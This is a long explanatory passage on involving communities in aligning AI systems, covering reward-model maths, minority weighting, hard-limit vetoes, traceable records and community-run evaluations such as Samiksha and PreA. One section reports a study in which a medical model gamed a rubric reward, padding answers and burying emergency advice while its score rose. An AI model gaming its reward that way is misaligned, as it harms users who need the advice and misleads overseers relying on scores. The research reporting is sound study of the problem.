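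In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared three of these routes. They turned survey answers into training data for 13 groups of Americans, such as Republicans, women and people on low incomes, and adapted four small language models to each group. On questions that divided the groups, the original models chose the target group's most common answer 29.1% of the time. A one-line prompt naming the group raised this to 30.2%, fine-tuning on answers to 37.7% and training on preference pairs to 40.6%.

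The prompt gave the model only a label, so we can learn little from the study about how well a detailed community guide would work. Models trained on 13,500 to 28,170 pairs per group still matched the group's usual answer less than half the time. Fine-tuning on answers also reduced every model's hedging by more than a point on a five-point scale, probably because the training answers all argued for one option without hedging.

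### How choices become a reward

Developers usually base a reward model on the Bradley–Terry model, which relates the chance that a person prefers answer A to the difference between the two answers' rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and the chance rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. If p is the share of choices that favour A, the formula can be turned round to find the lead:

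reward of A − reward of B = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose answer A urges the journalist to call the police and answer B sets out several options. Migrant reporters, for whom the police may be a danger, make 20% of the choices.

| Raters | Share of choices | How often they prefer A | A's reward minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other journalists | 80% | 85% | 1.73 |
| Migrant reporters | 20% | 10% | −2.20 |
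| Everyone together | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |

The pooled share preferring A is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70, and ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30) is 0.85. A reward model trained on all the choices puts A 0.85 above B, while one trained only on the migrant reporters' choices would put A 2.20 below B. The pooled model also predicts that a migrant reporter will prefer A 70% of the time, but the true figure is 10%. The error comes from the method, which treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared opinion, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

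The next stage of training can magnify the gap. Developers adjust the chatbot towards high-reward answers while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. If the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B at first, it gives A 70% of the time with a β of 1 and 98.6% of the time with a β of 5. At a β of 5, the answer preferred by the migrant reporters, who made a fifth of the choices, appears only 1.4% of the time.

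Training the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this method still has no theory of whose preferences count.

Halpern and colleagues show that, with three or more answers, the pooled reward behaves like a voting rule called the Borda count. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the reward ranks each answer by its average chance of beating another answer drawn at random. Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank "call the police" first, "here are your options" second and "ignore it" last. The other 45 rank "here are your options" first, "ignore it" second and "call the police" last. "Call the police" wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival, for an average of 0.55. "Here are your options" wins 45% of its comparisons with "call the police" and 100% with "ignore it",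 for an average of 0.725, so it gets the highest reward.

Pooling can thus favour a compromise over the majority's first choice, which may protect a minority, but it can also favour bland answers that nobody minds. The result depends too on which answers the developer includes in the comparison. If the pool contained twelve paraphrases of "call the police", each would average about 0.51 and "here are your options" would fall to 0.49, so an answer urging a call to the police would win even though no rater had changed their mind.

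Taking a majority vote on each pair before training discards still more information. With five raters drawn at random for each pair in the first example, A's lead would rise from 0.85 to about 1.64. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such choices with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Training on every rating reduced models' toxicity scores by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes. Five-point ratings also worked better than yes-or-no ratings.

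Averaging the ratings, at 0.229, did almost as well as keeping them all, even though an average also hides who disagreed. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority votes than for keeping each person's rating separate. A language model did the scoring, but its scores mostly agreed with those of human experts.

### What can be done for the minority

Weighting is the simplest remedy. In the police example, each migrant reporter's choice would have to count 3.5 times as much as anyone else's to erase A's lead. The model would then favour neither answer, which wouldn't suit either group. Heavier weights would favour B and disadvantage the 80%. Weighting can change which group's preference wins, but it can't serve both groups because the model is still trained on a single reward.

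Weighting can also harm the people it is meant to help. Suppose women journalists make up a small share of the platform's users but receive more threats than other users. One common method weights the data so that being a journalist no longer predicts whether a message is a threat. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) explains that this pulls each group's predictions towards the overall rate, which mostly reflects the larger group. In its tests, the shift for the group with the higher rate was −0.26 when that group was the minority and −0.07 when it was the majority. The method would therefore make the abuse classifier miss more of the threats sent to journalists.

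Separate reward models avoid forcing both groups onto one scale. The developer can start with a model trained on everyone's choices and continue training it on the minority's, as *PAFO* (2026) proposes. This requires enough choices from each group and a record of each person's group, which migrant reporters may not want to give. Someone still has to decide which reward model to use for a given answer.

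*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) builds reward models for seven countries. A general reward model predicted which answer a country's raters preferred 58.6% of the time on average. Training it further on each country's choices raised this to 62.1%, although accuracy fell in South Africa. The full method reached 63.4% by dropping choices that the general model already predicts and giving less weight to those it strongly contradicts, because these may be mistakes or extreme views.

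In the police example, one version of their formula would give a migrant reporter's choice of B a weight of e^−0.85, or 0.43. If the general model had scored A 3 points higher than B, the weight would be 0.05. Giving less weight to choices that conflict with the general model's scores is a reasonable precaution with anonymous raters, but a poor one with a community that was consulted because outsiders misjudge its situation. The choices that conflict most may be the ones the community was asked to supply. When Oh and colleagues used the weights without dropping any choices, accuracy on choices that the general model got wrong fell from 27.4% to 18.2%.

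A developer can instead train one model that takes the person's group as an input. This takes fewer resources than keeping several models, and the model can learn what the groups have in common from all their data. But the system has to know or guess each user's group. If it guesses wrong, it could advise a migrant reporter to go to the police, and even a correct guess could expose her immigration status. Group membership also predicts individual judgements poorly, so letting users choose the kind of advice they want would be better.

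Communities can also have their own models. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes "modular pluralism", in which a large model works with a pool of small ones, each trained on a different community's material. The large model can summarise their answers, pick the most relevant one or combine their probabilities. But someone has to train, host and update every small model, and a summary may merge the communities' views into one unless the interface shows them separately.

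The same amount of training data does not help every community equally. Zhao and colleagues used the same number of training pairs for Democrats and Republicans. The models already matched Democrats better, and training roughly doubled the gap. Training on women's answers produced roughly three times as much improvement as training on men's. Each group's model also learned only the group's most common answer, so a model presented as representing the whole group left out a large minority of it.

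### Why a hard limit should not be a penalty

Suppose the network bans any answer that tells a journalist a threat is harmless. The developer scores answers out of 10 and takes off 2 points for breaking the ban. A warm, detailed answer that calls the threat harmless would score 8, which the penalty lowers to 6. A duller answer that obeys the ban scores 5, so training favours the banned answer.

Doubling the penalty fixes this case, because the first answer now gets 4. But an answer that earns 10 and breaks the ban gets 6 and wins. The developer would have to make the penalty larger than any advantage an answer could gain elsewhere. A veto is simpler:

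final score = ordinary score × 1 if the answer respects every hard limit, or × 0 if it breaks one

The answer that scored 8 now gets 0 and ranks below the one that scored 5. *CARE* (2026) uses this formula to stop models from gaming a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also sets the score to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. The formula works only if ordinary scores are never negative, because otherwise an answer could raise its score by breaking a limit.

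*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows what can happen when critical criteria are only worth points. Its researchers trained a small model on medical questions with an ordinary weighted rubric. The model's score on the type of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One answer took 2,165 characters to reach the advice to call emergency services. In response to "My baby has a fever," the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

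The researchers found the reason by editing the original model's answers and rescoring them. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore omit that advice and more than make up for the lost reward by naming one more item.

Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also rewrote each group as a single standard and added a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. This brought the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. One reason may be that a good result in one group could make up for failure in another. The result supports treating the health workers' emergency exception as a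 veto rather than as one item among thirty, although a language model, not physicians, applied the criteria.

A veto also depends on the judge detecting the breach. In the example of the 8-point and 5-point answers, the answer that breaks the ban scores lower on average only if the judge catches more than 37.5% of breaches. Even then, the model may learn wordings that the judge tends to miss. If every answer the model tries breaks a limit, all of them score zero and the model can't learn which is better, so a community should keep its hard limits few and specific. Training only makes breaches less likely, so the developer needs a separate check on each answer to block the remaining ones before the user sees them.

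### Learning from what a community already accepts

All these routes need people to write, choose or approve something. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) proposes inferring a community's norms from its existing posts, so that nobody has to label anything. The method converts each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings lie close together. For a new question, it finds the 150 most similar past discussions and checks how closely each possible reply resembles the replies there. A reply with many others close to it counts as more acceptable than one with few. The method then forms preference pairs from these rankings and trains the chatbot on them.

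Gerard and Volkova first tested whether the method could identify which of two Reddit comments had won more support from a community's voters. Across seven communities, it was right between 57% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model trained on human preferences scored between 65% and 80%. The new method came close on a history forum (72% against 74%) but not on a cooking forum (57% against 72%). The method was more accurate when voters agreed more strongly.

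They then trained chatbots on posts from three eating-disorder support communities and from Russian-language groups documenting a conflict. Three language models judged which answers were more relevant and sounded more authentic. The table shows how often the models chose the new method's answers over those of three alternatives.

| Community | Unadapted model | Model shown examples in its prompt | Model fine-tuned on posts |
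|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict documentation | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The paper's text gives 58.8% instead of 53.8% for the Reddit comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, but the advantage is modest on either figure. The judges' verdicts matched the majority of three human experts in 78% of 200 sampled cases, but the experts were not a panel of community members. The judges also rated authenticity, not safety, and an answer that sounds authentic in an eating-disorder forum could still encourage someone to starve themselves.

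The method can also rank answers when none of them is good. In one example, a user defended buying a weight-loss drug from pharmacies that mix their own versions. A real member replied that nobody could guarantee such a product was safe. The method compared two generated replies and preferred an irrelevant definition of the keto diet.

A more basic objection is that a post may stay up without the community's approval. Moderators decide what to remove, active members write most of what remains, and the data doesn't show what silent readers or people who have left think. On the journalists' platform, a veiled threat that nobody reported would count as accepted speech, while journalists who left because of such threats would have no influence. The method also rewards replies for being typical, so it would give a correct but unusual warning a low score. People could change the norms it learns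 by flooding a forum with posts.

The members also did not agree to this use of their posts. Using existing posts spares vulnerable people from labelling painful material, and Gerard and Volkova suggest that it avoids the consent problems of asking them to do so, but people who were never asked have not consented. Gerard and Volkova also write that acceptance is not endorsement or consent, and that without community consent, governance and a means of redress, the method is a tool for analysis and not ready for deployment. A community could use it for analysis by reviewing the answers the method ranks highest and deciding which to reject.

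### Tracing a decision to the model's behaviour

A journalist who voted for the rule about the police should be able to find out what happened to it. The record Mushkani proposes links contributions to changes, tests and the versions of the system that people use. It also gives each contribution a permanent identifier. The table shows how the record might look for the journalists' rule, using invented details.

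| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Number 14: "Present the police as one option and mention that contacting them is risky for some people." Passed by 11 votes to 4, with the objections attached. |
| Data | 240 preference pairs, version 3. The developer removed 12 others and gave its reasons. |
| Training run | Run 27: the starting model, the weight of the network's pairs and their share of all training data (2%). |
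| Judge | The model that scored the answers, its version and its full instructions. |
| Behaviour | The chatbot followed the rule on 9 of the network's 50 test questions before the run and on 41 after it. |
| Release | Version 5.2, in use since 2 June. |
| Later changes | Version 5.3 followed the rule on only 33 questions. The developer must explain the drop within 14 days. |

The entries about removed pairs, weights and the judge matter most, because someone could alter any of them without changing the published rule. The developer can also give the network a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character. The network can then check whether the file of preference pairs has changed. A matching code does not prove that the developer used the file in training, so an outside auditor would have to check the training logs.

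People should be able to follow the record in both directions. The journalist can start with her vote and look for its effect, and a user who gets a bad answer can start with the product version and look for the rule that should have prevented it. If that rule never reached the training data, the network knows whom to ask. If it did, the data or the reward may have been too weak. Like stored labels, the public record should identify people by codes instead of names.

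Even a complete record may not show that the decision caused the improvement, because run 27 also used the other 98% of the training data, which might have taught the chatbot to be more careful about the police. To find out, the developer could repeat the run without the network's pairs and compare the two models on the same 50 questions, although retraining a large model may be too expensive.

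## Testing the trained model with the community

The journalists' chatbot followed the network's rule about the police on 41 of 50 test questions. But the rule could rest on a mistake, so following it doesn't guarantee that journalists get better advice than they would from a chatbot the developer had built alone. A project therefore needs both an adherence test, which checks whether the model follows the community's decisions, and a comparison test, which checks whether it is better than a model built without them.

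| | Adherence test | Comparison test |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | The version people will use | Two versions that differ only in whether the network shaped the training data |
| Test questions | Several for each decision, including cases where the rule should not apply | Half from the network, half from people who took no part |
| Who judges | Members who did not write the rule | Journalists and other affected people, who do not know which version wrote which answer; specialists check the facts |
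| What counts as success | A pass mark for each rule, fixed beforehand | The network's version wins without making things worse for anyone else |

### Does the model follow the decisions?

For the adherence test, the network turns each decision into plain cases, hard cases and near misses. A near miss might be a journalist asking about a message from a friend who has just visited her daughter's school. If the chatbot brings up the police, it has probably learned to react to the word "school" rather than to a threat. People who did not write the training examples should write the test questions, and the developer should not see the questions beforehand.

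A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the network should ask each question several times. This matters most for hard limits. If the chatbot breaks no limit in 50 independent answers, its true rate of breaches could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 independent answers with no breaches.

The network also has to distinguish a real change from chance. Version 5.3 of the chatbot followed the police rule on only 33 of the 50 questions. If ten answers got worse and two got better, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If 17 got worse and nine got better, the net drop is still eight, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time. The network should therefore keep the result for every question as well as the total.

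### Samiksha

In India, Karya (a data-work organisation), CIP and Microsoft Research India built Samiksha, a community test of health chatbots, and piloted it between June and August 2025. They tested existing models that had not been trained on the community's decisions, so the pilot measured whether those models already met the community's standards.

For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) first interviewed five civil-society organisations working in health care, which described what people ask and what a good answer looks like. From the interviews, the researchers drew up eight topics, such as maternal health and care for older people, plus a category for everything else. Fifteen paid data workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, 270 in each language. Many of the questions were about family as much as medicine. One worker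 asked what to do when the older women at home say a newborn should be breastfed immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

The researchers' own examples influenced what people wrote. A sample question about snakebite led to several about rat bites. The workers also wrote few urgent questions, and Hamna and colleagues suggest adding some from real chatbot logs. If members of the journalists' network invented every test message, they too might miss the threats that real stalkers send.

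The models Sarvam-M, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B each answered all 810 questions. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, evaluated the answers. They chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded a voice note explaining each choice. They also compared answers in pairs. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, did the same tasks in writing.

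The LLM judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while the human ratings were lower and varied much more. The correlation between a judge's score for an answer and the human score was about 0.13, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The two judges' scores correlated with each other at about 0.40. But judges and people broadly agreed on how the models ranked by average score, with Qwen3 highest and Llama lowest. An LLM judge may therefore identify the weakest of three models but still be poor at finding the individual answers a community would reject.

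The evaluators agreed less, even about the models, when they compared answers in pairs. People preferred Qwen3 overall, as did Sarvam-M, whose own answers were among those it judged. GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M.

The low correlation does not show whether the judge or the raters were more accurate. The raters were told to judge accuracy by "general perception", and they said afterwards that they found this difficult. They could easily have given a "yes" to a fluent answer with a wrong dose. The researchers had decided against writing reference answers because it would have taken experts a great deal of time and many questions had no single correct answer.

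The 0.13 figure is also hard to interpret by itself. When a judge gives almost everything full marks, its scores have little variation to correlate with anything. Hamna and colleagues do not report how well the human raters agreed with each other. A judge at 0.13 would be nearly as informative as another human rater if two raters correlated at only 0.2, but close to useless if they correlated at 0.8.

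Native speakers have a much stronger claim to be right about clarity and helpfulness, because they know which words their families use and what they can do with an answer at home. Agreement between the judges and native speakers was also lowest on helpfulness, at 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M. A project could reasonably leave helpfulness to community members and ask health workers to rate accuracy and safety, as Hamna and colleagues recommend for future rounds.

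The test left out some of the organisations' advice. They wanted chatbots to ask for missing details before answering and to avoid diagnosing too early, but each model gave only one answer per question, and none of the four criteria dealt directly with either request. A high score on Samiksha is therefore weak evidence that a model does what the organisations asked for.

### LLM judges on a larger scale

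The same three organisations later expanded the test to 11 languages and to law, education and finance as well as health. *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) reports on 23,785 questions and about 150,000 human assessments. It replaces the question about accuracy with one about trust, in which raters say whether they would rely on the answer, check it first or want an expert to check it. Raters can answer this from their own knowledge, but they may trust a wrong answer.

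People and LLM judges still ranked the models differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.27 between their rankings. If no models tied, they put about 64% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. The judges ranked GPT-5 first, while people who rated one answer at a time ranked it last of 14 models.

But when people compared two answers side by side, they ranked GPT-5 second. The rating method seems to have mattered almost as much as whether a person or a machine wrote the answer. One likely reason is that people rating single answers ticked faults on a form, such as excessive length or poor word choice, and GPT-5's answers tended to be long and full of jargon. In a direct comparison, a fuller answer may win despite these faults. A community test should therefore use both methods. It should also let raters reject both answers, as they did in 24% of the comparisons,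 because the better of two answers may still be bad.

The models in both rounds are now old, so the rankings matter less than the kinds of mistake people found. Some answers to Bengali questions assumed the user lived in Bangladesh. One recommended Bangladeshi payment services to someone in India asking about an electricity bill. A judge that shares the model's assumption could easily miss this mistake.

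Bhat and colleagues added examples of human ratings to the prompt of one AI judge, Sarvam-M. Its rankings then moved much closer to people's, and GPT-5 fell from first place to sixth. The examples helped a Qwen judge only a little, because it already agreed with people fairly well. The researchers still consider judges risky to use in training unless someone calibrates them and keeps checking for drift, because a model would learn whatever the judge rewards.

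*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends checking an LLM judge separately in each language and documenting which people it is compared with. For less-resourced languages, it also calls for human evaluation of at least a small subset. In the journalists' network, two members and the judge could each rate the same 200 answers. If the judge agrees with each member about as well as they agree with each other, it can take over routine scoring. Members should keep rating answers that might break a hard limit, because a judge that agrees with them on average can still miss the few answers that do.

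### Is the model better than one built without the community?

The developer should compare the community's model with a second trained model, not only with the untouched starting model, because almost any relevant training data might have helped. Both versions should have the same starting point, number of labels and budget. The journalists help write the guide and label the data for one version, and trained annotators use an expert-written guide for the other. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution came close to this design, since its two models differed only in whose principles they followed.

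Whoever writes the test questions can give one version of the model an advantage. Each version will probably do well on messages labelled by the group whose definition of a threat it was trained on, whether journalists or experts. Each group should therefore write half the questions, and the project should report the results for each half separately. It should also measure something that doesn't depend on either definition, such as how quickly moderators find messages that recipients later report to the police.

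Small differences take many comparisons to detect. If people prefer the community's version 60% of the time, the project needs about 200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If they prefer it 55% of the time, it needs almost 800. A workshop in which ten people compare five pairs of answers yields at most 50 comparisons, too few to reliably detect either preference.

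### What PreA learned from local consultations

PreA is a Chinese chatbot that interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist and writes a report for the doctor. Tao, Zhou and colleagues designed it with people from 11 provinces: 120 patients and caregivers, 53 doctors and nurses, and 36 community health workers (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026). The participants tried to provoke harmful or biased answers, and the team revised the chatbot's instructions in response.

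The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of PreA on 515 recorded consultations from clinics in the same provinces. Both versions interviewed 300 simulated patients. Experts scored the resulting reports out of 5 without knowing which version had written each one. The average score for diagnosis was 4.67 for the original and 2.47 for the copy. Scores for ordering tests fell from 4.23 to 2.21, and scores for taking a medical history from 4.56 to 3.86. The copy omitted a necessary diagnosis in 90 of the 300 cases and a necessary test in 118. It had also picked up the clinicians' unfriendly tone.

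The recordings captured what local clinicians did under pressure, which may be very different from what they or their patients would have chosen. Consultations averaged between about one and a half and four minutes, depending on the province. A doctor with a queue outside may skip a question, or may not need to ask it after examining the patient. The recording doesn't show why the doctor left the question out, and a model trained on it learns to leave it out for everyone. A community that wants a model to reflect its judgement should therefore correct such recordings before anyone trains on them, or at least mark what should have happened differently.

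Tao and colleagues conclude that co-design is a more effective strategy than passively collecting local data. Their experiment is good evidence of the danger of copying existing practice, but it does not isolate the effect of participation, because both versions were co-designed. The fine-tuned copy started with the same instructions as the original, and fine-tuning overrode them wherever the two conflicted. To measure what the community contributed, the researchers would also have needed a version with instructions written by experts alone. The experts who scored the reports also came from the same panels that had helped refine PreA, so the original may already have suited their preferences.

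The override matters to any community whose rules are in a prompt. If a developer fine-tunes the journalists' chatbot to make it friendlier, the chatbot may stop following the rule about the police even though nobody has changed the prompt. The network should repeat the whole adherence test after any further training, even on an unrelated subject.

Tao and colleagues' randomised trial tested whether using PreA before an appointment helps. They analysed 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China who used PreA alone, used it with help from staff or went to the specialist without it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not. Patients who used it also found communication easier (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44), although they knew which group they were in. Doctors rated PreA's reports 3.69 for coordinating care and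 the control group's 1.73, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Like the P&P Care trial, this one did not compare a co-designed chatbot with any other.

### Classifiers built with peacebuilders

Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis*, compared classifiers built with affected people against existing ones. Six peacebuilders in Kenya and five in Sudan helped define the problem, write the categories and label social media posts. The Sudanese group chose to focus on hate speech, and the Kenyan group on polarising language, such as posts that dehumanise or vilify another group.

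At least three people labelled each post, and the others reviewed any post that seemed hateful or polarising. The groups discussed posts that divided them and labelled some again. A tie counted as the less serious label. The researchers kept some of the posts out of training and used them to test the finished classifiers.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags:

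F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier cannot do well by flagging everything or almost nothing. The Sudanese classifier had a precision of 0.425 and a recall of 0.388 on hate speech, which gives an F1 of 0.41. Its reported score of 0.673 is a "macro" F1, the average of that 0.41 and an F1 of about 0.94 for non-hateful posts.

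The macro score makes the classifier look better at finding hate speech than it is. Its recall of 0.388 means it found about 138 of the 355 hateful posts in the test set. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, is even more misleading. The classifier's accuracy was 92.0%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 92.4% because so few posts were hateful.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
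|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan: built with peacebuilders | 0.425 | 0.388 | 0.673 |
| Sudan: best existing Arabic model tested | 0.289 | 0.263 | 0.606 |
| Sudan: keyword tool the peacebuilders had used before | 0.131 | 0.099 | 0.527 |
| Kenya: built with peacebuilders | 0.370 | 0.156 | 0.606 |
| Kenya: best existing model tested | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.635 |

In Sudan the new classifier scored best on every measure. Cheboi and colleagues write that it "substantially outperforms" the others, but also that "the numerical differences are not significant". They describe no statistical test, so by "not significant" they may have meant only that the differences were modest.

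In Kenya, an existing model had a higher macro F1 than the peacebuilders' classifier. The existing model found 21 of the 64 polarising posts in the test set and raised 65 false alarms, while the peacebuilders' classifier found ten and raised 17. The Kenyan training data contained only 70 polarising posts out of 5,653, because the researchers had drawn posts at random and few were polarising. Community participation cannot make up for so few examples. Searching for more polarising posts to add to the training data might have helped, as long as the test posts remained a random sample.

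Neither result isolates the effect of participation. The existing models were trained on other posts, labelled under other definitions, while the peacebuilders labelled both the training posts and the test posts for the new classifiers. Only the new classifiers were therefore trained on the definition used to label the test posts. A fairer comparison would have other trained annotators label the same training posts with an ordinary guide, and train a second classifier on their labels.

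The scores are more useful as a measure of how well the Sudanese classifier applies the peacebuilders' definition of hate speech, assuming that definition is right for their work. The classifier applies it better than their old keyword tool did, but still misses about six in ten hateful posts. It could help a small team find material to read, but the team could not rely on it to establish that a week had been calm.

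### Supervision after release

A classifier can also become less accurate without anyone changing it, because people change how they use words. By the time of the Sudanese project, people were using an Arabic term meaning "the wonderful ones" to spread ethnic hatred. A fluent Arabic speaker who had not followed the conversation could have read it as harmless. Cheboi and colleagues warn that a classifier may be out of date within months, so a community that approves a release has to keep testing it.

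One way to test a trained model with the community is a participatory audit, in which the people a system affects help evaluate it. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito et al., 2026) used this method to look for blind spots in search rankings.

In *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), 16 queer people at an AI conference spent 90 minutes examining four kinds of system, including automatic removal of sexually explicit images. Each group used a worksheet that covered the process from defining the problem to evaluating the system. The group looking at image removal asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition reflected. It also wanted people to be able to report wrongly flagged posts and get a timely reply.

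The participants had technical backgrounds and worked from descriptions of typical systems, not live products. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ordinary technical audit for comparison, so they cannot show that the participants found harms such an audit would have missed. A workshop like this can suggest what to test, but someone still has to run the tests on the actual system.

Tools for testing models with communities are becoming available. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) announced free auditing software from the PHAWM project for organisations, policymakers and the public. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes designing such tools with educators in Hawai'i. It points out that earlier work mostly supported individual users and paid less attention to the harms particular communities experience.

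The journalists' network should test the abuse classifier every month and after every change to the model or its instructions. The network needs a fixed set of messages to compare versions and a fresh set to catch new language. A random sample alone would contain too few threats. At the rate found in Kenya, 500 random posts would include only about six polarising ones, so members should add recent messages that worried them.

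The network also needs evidence that the platform does not control. The Worker's Algorithmic Observatory helps drivers and couriers pool their own data to investigate how companies such as Uber and DoorDash set pay and schedules. According to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026), the Observatory's long-running collection has become a valuable record that no single snapshot could match. The journalists could likewise log the threats they receive and whether the classifier flagged each one. MindBench, another project on the Coalition's list, recruits people with a history of mental illness to rate language models and lets some of them help direct the project.

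**Complaints.** Anyone the classifier affects should be able to complain, including people without an account, such as the journalist's daughter. Developers often overlook people who don't use their system. In a survey reported in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% of practitioners said their system affected such people, but only 11% had involved them. Each complaint should get a reference number and a reply by a deadline. If it is justified, the person should also get a remedy, and the case should be added to the next test set.

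The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often the classifier fails. Participants in Pranav and colleagues' study observed that people whose posts keep disappearing learn to censor themselves. Complaints may therefore fall because people have stopped posting, so the network should also ask former users why they left.

The platform and the network should agree in advance on what will trigger relabelling, because after a failure they may disagree about whether it was serious. The thresholds in this table are invented.

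| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Two members report that a phrase has acquired a hostile meaning | Label 100 recent messages that contain it, date the change in the guide and relabel messages sent since then |
| A new version does worse on the fixed test by more than chance would explain | Keep the old version in use until the developer finds the cause |
| Five people make similar complaints within a month | Members review a sample of related messages within a week |
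| Members and the LLM judge disagree on more than a fifth of sampled answers | Stop using the judge's scores in training until someone has recalibrated it |
| Anyone confirms a breach of a hard limit | Block similar outputs the same day and consider suspension |

The team needs to know when a phrase changed meaning because the old labels may have been right when people made them. If the team relabelled every past use of "the wonderful ones" as hateful, it would train the classifier to treat uses that were once compliments as hate speech.

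**Suspension.** None of these auditing projects reports giving participants a binding power to stop a system, so anyone designing such a right has no tested model to copy. A contract could let the network suspend the classifier for 72 hours if a set number of members present evidence of a listed harm. The body that settles disputes would then extend or end the suspension. Even if the suspension ran out, the classifier would have to pass the test it had failed before the platform could restart it.

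Suspending a system can also hurt people. If the platform switched off the abuse classifier, every journalist would lose its protection while the parties argued about one kind of mistake. The network should therefore be able to suspend a single function, such as automatic deletion, while the classifier continues to flag messages for moderators. The platform should also keep the last approved version ready. Similarly, a health chatbot that has started to give confident diagnoses could be stopped from discussing possible diseases but still provide emergency advice and clinic details, as long as those functions pass their own tests.

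## What the process costs and where it breaks down

Workshops, labelling sessions and monthly tests all take up the journalists' network's time, which someone has to fund. Gao and colleagues report what they paid participants in the feminicide project but not what they spent on translators or staff, so anyone basing a budget on their rates has to make assumptions about the other costs.

### A budget for a small project

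Suppose the network holds one workshop in English and one in Spanish to revise the annotation guide, each with ten participants and two facilitators. Twelve members then label 1,000 messages, with three people labeling each message. At one label a minute, the labeling takes 50 hours in total.

The feminicide project paid participants $60 and facilitators $100 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop. It paid everyone $40 for the individual labelling afterwards, plus $50 to $150 for people who labelled at least five articles. The budget uses the lowest supplement, $50.

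| Item | Calculation | Cost | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop participants | 20 × $60 | $1,200 | Published |
| Facilitators | 4 × $100 | $400 | Published |
| Labelling | 12 × ($40 + $50) | $1,080 | Published |
| Translating the guide and other materials | 6,000 words × $0.12 | $720 | Assumed |
| Interpreting one joint meeting | 2 interpreters × $300 | $600 | Assumed |
| Counselling | 10 sessions × $80 | $800 | Assumed |
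| Staff time | 240 hours × $35 | $8,400 | Assumed |
| **Total** | | **$13,200** | |

Members receive $2,680, about a fifth of the total, while staff time accounts for nearly two-thirds. Halving members' pay would save only 10%. If the staff needed half as many hours, members' share would still be only 30%. The budget excludes any work after labelling. Paying ten members $20 an hour to test the classifier for two hours a month each would add $4,800 a year.

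Paying by the task can hide a very low wage. In the first round of Samiksha, the Indian test of health chatbots, workers earned 10 rupees for each question they wrote or adapted and 20 rupees for each evaluation. Hamna and colleagues report that each worker wrote about 50 questions and adapted about 50 more, which comes to roughly 1,000 rupees, or $11. Tattle, the Indian organisation that builds datasets on online abuse, paid 1,200 rupees for one hour. To match that, a Samiksha worker would have had to write a question every 30 seconds. Hamna and colleagues don't say how long the tasks took, so the actual hourly wage is unknown. Projects that plan to pay by the task should time a few people beforehand and convert the rate to an hourly wage.

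Task rates make a large test cheap. Samiksha's workers produced 1,590 questions. If one worker rated each of the 2,430 answers and one compared each of the 2,430 pairs, the whole job would have cost about 113,000 rupees, or $1,270, not counting staff time and training.

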